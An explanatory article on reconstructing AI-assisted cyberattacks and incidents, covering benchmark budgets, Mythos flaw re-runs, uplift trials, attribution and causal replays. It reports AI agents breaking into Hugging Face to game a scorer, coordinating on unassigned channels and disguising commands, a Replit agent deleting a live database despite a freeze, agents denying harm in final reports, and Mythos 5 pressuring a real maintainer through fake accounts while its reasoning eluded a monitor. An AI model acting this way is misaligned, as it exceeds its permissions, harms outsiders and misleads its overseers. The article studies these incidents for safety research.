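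AISI does the first part by reporting results at several budgets, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. If success rates are still rising when the test ends, the score is only a minimum. If they have levelled off, more computing probably wouldn't have helped, and the failure is evidence of a limit, at least with that scaffold. AISI also wants testers to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which some organisations do but many don't.

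A low limit can still be useful for comparing models under equal conditions. In one set of tests, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold because the latest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can manage. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A failure under that cap is therefore poor evidence that a determined attacker would have failed.

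Forescout's study is a good example of specifying which attacker a test represents. Forescout tested whether inexperienced or opportunistic attackers with some familiarity with the field could use AI models to find and exploit new vulnerabilities reliably, and it used simple instructions to match their skill level. Kimi K2.5's five failures on OpenNDS are some evidence that these attackers couldn't do so with that model, but little evidence about what a skilled team could do by combining the same model with the team's own tools.

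Irregular proposes also measuring effort in money, by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success usually falls as testers raise the budget for each run, then rises again once the extra money goes mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Testers therefore have a non-arbitrary reason to stop at the turning point. When every run fails, they can't calculate a cost per success, but they can still use the ceiling on the success rate to estimate a minimum. Thirty failures at $10 each would suggest that a success costs at least about $88 on average. This minimum rules out very little, because almost any theft worth reconstructing would have paid far more than $88.

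The date of the attack also limits how far supporters of the claim can blame a failure on too little effort. If the question is what models could have done on the day of the theft, later models and scaffolds are irrelevant. A larger token budget is still relevant, because the attacker could have bought more tokens that day. A failure with the models and tools of the time, at a budget where adding tokens had stopped improving results, would be fairly strong evidence against the claim. In its tests on multi-step attacks, AISI had not found such a budget even at 100 million tokens.

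## What does it show when a model succeeds?

An elicitation gap is not a concern when an agent succeeds, but the agent usually started with help that the real attacker lacked. The tester already knows that the target has a flaw, and often which file or contract contains it. Unlike contamination, this hindsight reaches the agent through the tester's choices, so it can help even a model that has read nothing about the attack.

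### Finding the Mythos flaws again

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the flaws the model found, including the old FreeBSD flaw and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an outsider crash a machine. Two security companies, Vidoc Security and AISLE, then tested whether models that were already public could find some of the same flaws. These were tests of discovery rather than attack, but as in a reconstruction, the testers know where the flaw is, and the result depends on how much of that knowledge they pass on to the model.

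Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* covers five cases, with three runs per model in an open-source scaffold:

| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | Full, 3 of 3 | Full, 3 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | Full, 3 of 3 | Full, 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD (operating system) | Full, 3 of 3 | Failed, 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
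| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

A full result means the model identified the same underlying mistake. On FFmpeg, both models found only the right general area. On wolfSSL, the closest run identified a missing check in the right place but gave the wrong reason why it mattered.

Opus 4.6 came out in February, before FreeBSD patched its flaw, so it can't have learned the answer from the patch or the announcement, though it may have seen MIT's 2007 fix. Vidoc Security gave more important help by choosing the file. The model under test then divided the file into chunks (42 for FreeBSD), and a separate agent examined each one. The agents' instructions named particular lines, but Vidoc Security says the model had picked those ranges itself when it divided the file. The instructions published for FreeBSD and Botan don't describe the flaws.

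Anthropic's agents had also concentrated on one file each, but Anthropic had to pay for all the files where they found nothing. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues write that the smaller figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Vidoc Security's figure of less than $30 per file also depends on hindsight. Searching all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core at $30 each would cost about $1 million, although a sensible searcher would skip most of them.

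AISLE gave the models it tested more help. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, extracted the single function containing each flaw, added some background, and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models in a single prompt, without tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. On the OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the full chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and a third declared the code secure. Fort concludes that the ability to find such flaws is already widespread, but acknowledges the hints and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an autonomous search.

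Such conditions easily get lost when others repeat a result. Schneier and David Lie write in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE "was able to replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" using smaller models. AISLE's published test covered two of them, and it checked only whether the models could recognise a flaw in code that somebody had already picked out. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw".

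### False alarms and whole files

A reader, Chase Brower, found that one of AISLE's models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the patched FreeBSD function. Fort then ran the models on both versions, using the patched one as a matched control. Six models had three runs on each version. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the patched one in 12 of 18. Three of the six flagged the patched version every time. Those three models' original success is almost worthless as evidence, since they would have given the same answer if there had been no flaw.

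False alarms matter far more in a search than in a re-run. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. The model would get a perfect score in a re-run on the one flawed function, but in a search of all 1,000 it would flag about 667, and 666 of those alarms would be false. The error rate on ordinary code is probably lower than on patched functions, which still look a lot like flawed ones.

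Schneier and Lie point out that Anthropic hadn't published the false-alarm rate of Mythos Preview's unfiltered output either, so that rate is missing for both sides of the comparison.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much narrowing the search helps. Semgrep, which makes the code scanner that missed the phpIPAM flaw, gave five models code containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs with the whole file and eight with only the relevant function. No whole-file run fully identified either flaw, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of its whole-file runs. With only the function, Opus 4.6 identified all three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in one run and two parts in the other seven. All three flagship models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD mistake in every run with only the function.

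Semgrep concludes that models find these flaws reliably only if the tester describes how the flaw works. Its own FreeBSD results don't quite support this, since isolating the function was enough for the flagship models. Vidoc Security's results don't either, since Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs without anyone picking out the function by hand. Splitting the file into chunks probably explains much of the difference. Vidoc Security may also have graded more generously, because it accepted an equivalent root cause, while Semgrep required all three parts.

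The several results in this dispute for Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw therefore range from 0 of 8 to 3 of 3. It is true that the model can find the flaw, but that statement leaves out most of what a reader needs to know, including how much the results vary.

### AISLE's replies

Fort's *System Over Model* responds to the complaint about hand-picked code by describing a simple scanner that puts every file in a program through the same steps. A cheap model writes notes on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. Fort tested the scanner on the FreeBSD file before and after the patch, again with six models and three runs each. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the unpatched file and wrongly reported it once in the patched file.

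The earlier control also included three of the models. Their correct verdicts on the patched code rose from 5 of 9 to 8 of 9, while their detections of the real flaw fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. The scanner seems to have made them more discriminating but also more likely to miss the flaw. However, a clean result on the patched file means only that the scanner didn't report this flaw. It could still have raised other false alarms.

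Fort also tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, an encryption library. The scanner reliably detected only a handful, and Fort presents detailed results for the one it detected most reliably. So published re-runs may favour cases that worked.

The scanner then went through FreeBSD's entire core in 10 hours. Hundreds of findings passed its own review, and Fort's team checked the 30 to 40 that it rated highest. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed at least one. Nobody had pointed the models at these bugs, and hindsight can't explain them, so they are better evidence for Fort's thesis than the re-runs were. They don't show that the scanner would have uncovered the flaw that Mythos Preview found in practice, because a correct report of it would have been one among hundreds and might have ranked too low for anyone to read.

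An outside test suggests that this concern is real. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two freely downloadable models. Both seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but it was among the results, along with roughly 30 false alarms. An extra review stage cut the false alarms to five.

By June, AISLE was citing new discoveries instead of re-runs. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts three officially registered FreeBSD vulnerabilities for Anthropic and three for AISLE in the same release cycle. New discoveries avoid the problem of hindsight, but the count doesn't show how much money or human effort each company spent.

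Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on finding vulnerabilities separately from the evidence on exploiting them. On an index built mostly from exploit tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance in discovery is less clear. Companies with access to the model reported many more vulnerabilities, but they were also spending much more to find them, and earlier models might have found the same ones for the same money.

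This reading seems right for the re-runs too. Vidoc Security didn't attempt the full FreeBSD attack, and AISLE's models only discussed how one might work. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. So Opus 4.6 could be as good as Mythos Preview at recognising the FreeBSD flaw and still be far worse at carrying out attacks.

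### What a hint does to the question

EVMbench's hint experiment puts numbers on the same effect for exploitation. Peng and colleagues report that hints raised an agent's score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Elsewhere they give 62.5% and 95.8%, and they mention that two versions of the EVMbench paper have slightly different figures. The second set includes an intermediate step:

| Help given to GPT-5.2 | Exploitation score | What the score measures |
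|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | Finding a flaw and exploiting it |
| A hint about the faulty mechanism | 76.4% | Exploiting a flaw that someone else has found |
| A further hint related to the grading | 95.8% | Exploiting it with guidance on what the test requires |

All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The last shows what an AI could do with a well-informed adviser, so it doesn't show that an AI could have carried out an attack alone.

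The steps also bear on EVMbench's claim that discovery is the main obstacle. The hint about the mechanism added about 14 percentage points, and the grading hint added another 19. If discovery were nearly the whole difficulty, the first hint should have brought most of the gain. Part of the remaining difficulty may have come from the test itself, for example if agents carried out a real attack that didn't meet the grader's requirements.

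A test should give the model the same help the attackers had, but investigators often don't know what that was. Even a test without explicit hints tells the model which target to attack, and finding a vulnerable target can be hard. When Xiao and colleagues ran agents on 2,849 contracts with no known flaw, the agents found only two flaws.

### Models that came too late

A model can't have enabled an attack that happened before its release. Choosing thefts from after the model's knowledge cutoff doesn't exclude such attacks, because developers spend months training and testing a model between its cutoff and its release. A theft in those months is a fair test of the model's ability, but the thief couldn't have used the model.

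For the three leading models on SCONE-bench, the gap was five to seven months:

| Model | Counts thefts after | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 March 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 159 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 March 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 212 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 June 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 176 days |

Xiao and colleagues published their results in December 2025, soon after Opus 4.5 was released, so almost all of the 13 thefts it reproduced very likely happened before anyone outside Anthropic and its testers could use it. They describe its $3.7 million as an estimate of what the agents could have stolen "had they been pointed to these smart contracts throughout 2025". The agents weren't available for most of 2025, so the estimate is wrong as history, but it makes good sense as a warning about the following year, when the models would be available and contracts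 with similar flaws would still be around.

A few published studies match the model to the date of the attack. The clearest example is Peng and colleagues' study, in which no agent managed a theft. In the updated SCONE-bench, which Cheng and colleagues based on thefts reported in 2026, the dates match for Opus 4.5 but not necessarily for models released that year, including Mythos Preview.

The search of contracts with no known flaw gives a smaller but more direct example. Sonnet 4.5 found a flaw four days after its public release, and a thief used the same flaw four days later. This case shows that a publicly available model could have produced the exploit before the theft, without anyone telling it which contract to attack.

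Release dates are only a rough guide to who had access. According to Schneier and Lie, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview at first, so an ordinary thief couldn't have used it even after its announcement. Developers also have models before the public does. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so a rule based on public release would have wrongly excluded it.

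### From an agent's success to a person's

Suppose a test has no leaks, gives no hints beyond what the attackers knew, and uses a model of the right date. A success then shows that an agent could have produced a working exploit, but not that a particular kind of person could have carried out the attack.

An exploit is only part of an attack. Cheng and colleagues note that many earlier benchmarks required only proof that a flaw was real, which doesn't show an attacker could do harm with it. They add that an attacker may get just one try, so an exploit that works only occasionally may be of little use. The attacker also has to choose the victim, avoid getting caught and, in a theft, get away with the money.

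Real targets may also have defenders. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found that it couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since overcome that limit, beating AISI's hardest practice network. But success against an undefended copy is weak evidence of what a model could have done to a target whose staff would have noticed the intrusion and cut it off.

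Measuring uplift also requires a comparison group. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This is striking evidence of what the model can do with little guidance. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody recorded what similar engineers achieved without the model, and employees of an AI company aren't typical beginners.

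*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. The participants worked on a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

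In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce this difference, but so few people finished that the result is also compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps.

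The trial found at most a modest effect, though a reader might have expected a large one from the models' scores alone, since they had already outperformed experts on written biology tests. The trial doesn't show how newer models would do, and computer attacks may be different, because an agent can carry out every step itself without needing the user to do physical work.

RAND, a research organisation, ran a comparable trial for AISI on computer attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes how 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improvement with AI was not statistically significant, and that people almost never solved the harder challenges even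 with AI.

Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans on offensive tasks and concluded that the agents of April 2026 had made offensive abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. There is a good argument for inferring uplift from ability in this way. If an agent can complete an attack from a simple instruction, anyone who can run the agent can do at least as well, however little they know. The argument gets weaker the more the agent depends on expert set-up.

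People can also gain from a model that fails on its own. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 40 people eight hours to break into a test network. They were grouped into 20 pairs, matched mainly by experience, and one member of each pair could use an AI coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Those with AI produced more valid findings and reached more machines, and more of them found weaknesses inside the network, although the best individual score came from someone working without it. The same agent, running alone with the same time limit, never gained a foothold on any internal machine. A tester who ran only the agent would have recorded a failure and missed the help it gave to people who knew how to use it.

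## Can a re-run show whether an AI system was involved, and why it acted?

When a model succeeds in robbing a copy of a contract, it is natural to suspect that a model robbed the original. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little the success supports that suspicion:

odds after the re-run = odds before × (chance of success on the copy if an AI did it ÷ chance of success if a person did it)

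As models get better at repeating attacks that people carried out, a successful re-run becomes weaker evidence that an AI system was involved. Suppose models can repeat 90% of the attacks that AI systems carried out and 60% of those that people carried out. A success then multiplies the odds of AI involvement by 1.5, which would raise an investigator's estimate from 50% to 60%. If models could repeat only 5% of the human attacks, the same success would raise it from 50% to about 95%.

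On the first set of figures, a failed re-run would lower the probability to 20%, assuming the tester's agents can repeat 90% of AI attacks. Peng and colleagues' agents failed at every theft they tried, so a failure by similar agents would hardly change the probability.

Investigators have also tried to infer who was responsible for an attack from how sophisticated it was, since few groups could carry out the most sophisticated ones. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), sophistication is no longer a reliable signal. An activist using stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

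The techniques used in an attack don't show whether an AI was involved either. In a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, spies had an AI agent run much of the operation, but they used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers typically do. Anthropic could fit all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity into the standard public catalogue of attack techniques, which has no category for an AI that directs an attack.

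### Logs, developers' records and traces of a tool

The strongest evidence of AI involvement is a record of the AI at work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on someone else's server. The owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's entire working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS. They recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, with logs of his instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning.

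The logs prove that AI was involved and show how the work was divided. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude identified possible flaws and wrote the exploits. Re-running the 14 break-ins could not have separated his contribution from the agents'. The logs are less helpful for identifying him. Help Net Security reports that his copy of the Claude agent had previously belonged to a software developer, so account details alone could have led investigators to the wrong person.

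Researchers usually get such logs because an attacker made a mistake. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs, which AI coding tools leave on the machines that run them. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The collection is good evidence of the ways careless attackers use AI, but it can't show what share of all attacks involve AI.

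If the model runs on a developer's own servers, the developer may also have records of the attack. OpenAI had records of its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But it did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a shared message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

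The transcripts also corrected the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had first described the models as looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. A successful re-run against a copy of Hugging Face would have shown that the models could break in, but not why they did.

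The investigation had its own limits. OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. These limits matter more for the details of what particular agents did and why, and they cast no real doubt on whose models attacked Hugging Face.

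Traces of a known tool are weaker evidence than logs. Artex is a free program that lets AI models carry out break-ins with little human direction. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and criminals were using it by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that Artex has no model of its own and works with many, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Traces of Artex therefore show that an AI model was probably involved but not which one, so a tester wouldn't know which model to re-run.

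In November 2026, US intelligence agencies found a breach of a system that analyses publicly available information. People familiar with the matter believed the hackers had used Artex, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. Investigators did not yet know who was responsible, but two of these people said early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed to China.

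By 4 December, officials were quite confident that hackers linked to China had broken in, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which relayed a later New York Times report. They also thought hackers had probably used Artex against an FBI crime database. The public evidence for both conclusions is still mostly statements from officials.

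The use of Artex alone is a poor reason to suspect China, because anyone could download it. The FBI links it to various attackers, including thieves who took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, quotes an Atlantic Council fellow who says China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. That would be stronger evidence if the breach had come soon after Artex's release. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex installations exposed on the internet.

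Attackers can also tamper with the traces. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists signs such as the tool's name in file names and in the labels programs use to identify themselves, but warns that attackers may change or fake those labels. An attacker could therefore remove the name Artex, or presumably add it to mislead investigators.

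### Testing a reported cause

Re-runs are more useful for explaining why an AI agent acted, once investigators know that it did. ROGUE-AI, a system that Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University published in November 2026, tests the reported causes of incidents in which AI agents caused harm. In most of these incidents, the agents were doing ordinary work.

In one of its examples, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to the incident report, the underlying problem was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

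Wang and colleagues treat such a report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, the agent's action and the resulting harm. In their version of the Replit case, the task is to fix a broken search function. The hazard is that the program's tests use the live database, the action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of the live records.

They then build the environment twice. The incident version contains the hazard. The other, the matched control, lacks it but keeps whatever makes the action attractive. In the Replit control, the agent can still run the tests, but they use a temporary database. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is the difference between the two rates of harm:

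τ(*M*) = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

Here "do" means that the researchers set the condition themselves rather than just observing it. This matters because companies that let agents reach live databases may also be careless in other ways, so comparing companies could lead us to attribute harm to database access when it had another cause. Across the five models that Wang and colleagues tested, agents wiped the live records in about half of the Replit runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

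A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour leads to the harm when the hazard is present | A test that no agent could fail |
| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour leads to the harm in the control | Harm from another source |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | A second cause, such as a changed instruction |
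| Natural path | An agent doing the task normally meets the hazard, with no stronger inducement than the report describes | Luring the agent into the mistake |
| Fidelity to the report | Every detail comes from the report or a primary source, or is a marked neutral default | Testing a different incident |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference between the versions is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that rebuild. The other two determine whether the result applies to the reported incident. To check the builds, the researchers run a scripted reckless agent and a careful one. The reckless agent must cause harm in the incident version but never in the control, and the careful agent must cause no harm in either. To review the path to the hazard, they use a model from a different company than the builder's.

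A program determines whether harm occurred by checking the files, records or messages at the end of the run. The agents' own accounts would have been less reliable. In 77 of the 136 runs in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

### What the ROGUE-AI results mean

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control runs.

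The second condition requires that harm be impossible in the controls, so a good control should show a rate of zero whatever the model is like. The low rate there confirms that nothing else in the build causes the harm, but the main finding is that current agents still make the mistake 18% to 33% of the time when they have the chance.

Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. That figure is not comparable with the rates for the five models. A replication counted as reproduced if even one run caused harm, and the total includes later attempts with other models and revised builds:

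| Stage | Replications reproduced | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with the five current models | 57 | 57 of 108 (53%) |
| Older or weaker models, with no change to the build | 23 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Later rounds, after changes such as more time or a missing product detail | 16 | 96 of 108 (89%) |

The 53% better indicates which mistakes current models still make. The researchers view the 23 cases that needed older or weaker models as mistakes that current models no longer make. The 16 later successes are harder to interpret because the researchers revised those builds after seeing them fail. They allowed only changes consistent with the report and made the same changes to the controls, which guards against inventing a new hazard. But they kept revising until a model caused harm or no permitted change remained, so this stage could only raise the total.

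A control can show that the hazard matters, but not why the agent ran into it. To find out why, the researchers tested warnings on the replications where each model had most often caused harm. When they followed each tool result with a note naming the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the rates for the other four models fell to 62% or less. A note of equal length that didn't mention the hazard left the rates between 83% and 98%, so the warning didn't work just by interrupting the agent.

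They also returned to the first harmful step in 208 runs and had the same model choose again, changing one thing at a time. In 118 of the runs, at least one change removed much of the harm. In 94 of those 118, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never noticed the hazard. But in 42 of the 208 runs, agents kept causing harm even with a warning directly before the step, so lack of knowledge explains many of the mistakes, but not all.

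Prior knowledge of the incidents probably had little effect on the results. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. Models caused harm in those 12 replications about as often as in the rest.

The results are weaker evidence about the original events. Reports rarely name the model involved or include its instructions or the conversation that led to the harmful step. In the Replit case, the experiment shows that a shared database can lead current agents to destroy live data, but not which command the original agent ran, what it had just read or whether it would have behaved differently with another database. Even a strong result shows only that the reported cause is enough to produce this kind of harm in some current agents. The harm in 2025 could have had a different cause.

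The result for a single incident may also depend heavily on how the builder filled the gaps in the report. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rate of harm was similar, but only 6 of the 11 had the same outcome in both versions, with the incident recurring in both or in neither. The average across many incidents is more reliable.

Failing to reproduce an incident doesn't show that the report was wrong. Of the 12 replications that never reproduced the incident, seven involved destructive commands or cloud services, and their reports contained little information about what had led the agent to act.

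A replication may have to leave out much of the original incident. ROGUE-AI rebuilt only the beginning of the Hugging Face incident, when agents started to coordinate on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. It ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on an isolated network and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish. Of those 35 agents, 11 asked for help on a shared board listed in their configuration. When the configuration listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted on the board.

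This is good evidence that an available channel and an impossible task can be enough to start such coordination. But in METR's account, one of the agents had set up the main board itself, so the replication made the first step easier. It also used a different model and did not reproduce the attack. For these reasons, it does not explain why 700 agents broke into another company's systems.

### Replaying Mythos 5's conduct

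AISI could study its own July 2026 incident more directly, because it had the complete transcript and access to the model. Besides attacking a real software project, Claude Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, it called the people it targeted "personas". If it honestly believed that they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop.

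Järviniemi and colleagues added as many as 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, to show that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. They ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

Once the evidence included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. The true attack rate under those conditions is therefore very unlikely to be below about 87%.

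The researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and attacks fell to 3 in 25. They rightly stress that even 3 is too many. The fall is also evidence about the cause, because the instruction changed the model's behaviour far more than the facts about who would be harmed did.

A mistaken belief may still have contributed to the original incident. The original summary used words like "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral language in all their experiments. The replay therefore shows that the model would attack without those cues, but it doesn't rule out that they influenced the model in July. The separate answers also don't directly show what the model believed while working, since a question about harm may prompt it to consider something it would otherwise ignore.

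Järviniemi and colleagues think the better explanation is motivated reasoning, meaning that the model accepted bad arguments because they allowed it to continue. They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 often treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers use one. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but an incompetent reasoner should also make mistakes that support the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well.

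Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated security exercises. Each gave a model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to break into it, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider. They ran eight models, with between 200 and 500 runs per model for the attack rates:

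| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
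| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The attack was not a fluke for Mythos 5. The result for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. But its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is also a poor safeguard, since Mythos 5 thought a real person was part of a simulation.

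Anthropic worked with AISI on the investigation and published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both Anthropic and AISI judged the conduct more harshly than an honest mistake about who was real. Anthropic had also examined separate incidents in its own tests. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in those incidents, and that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

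AISI and Anthropic agree, which adds some confidence, but their conclusions aren't fully independent because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI has also given METR access for a separate review.

Neither the clarifications nor the 100 exercises can show where the tendency came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, even when it had reasoned away an objection, but they didn't have enough information about its training to test this. To settle this, investigators would need much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to let outsiders run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would also remove parts of the training data to see whether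 the behaviour changes.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A reconstruction of a theft usually tells the agent to find a flaw and exploit it. That is a reasonable way to measure ability, since a thief would give the same order, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the agent would have stolen without being asked. At Hugging Face and in AISI's test, nobody had asked the models to attack an outsider, so an explanation of those incidents has to include what the models tend to do.

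Testing what a model can do and testing what it tends to do require opposite conditions. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, so testers should give it good tools, clear encouragement and many attempts. They need to keep the situation ordinary when testing what it tends to do, and count how often the behaviour occurs. ROGUE-AI forbids extra encouragement because it would spoil that result.

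A model can be very capable of an attack but rarely attempt one. Mythos 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on nearly all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, yet it tried to attack an outsider in only 0.3% of AISI's runs. A model can also have a low rate because it is inclined to attack but lacks the ability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. It might have gone further with fewer obstacles or more skill.

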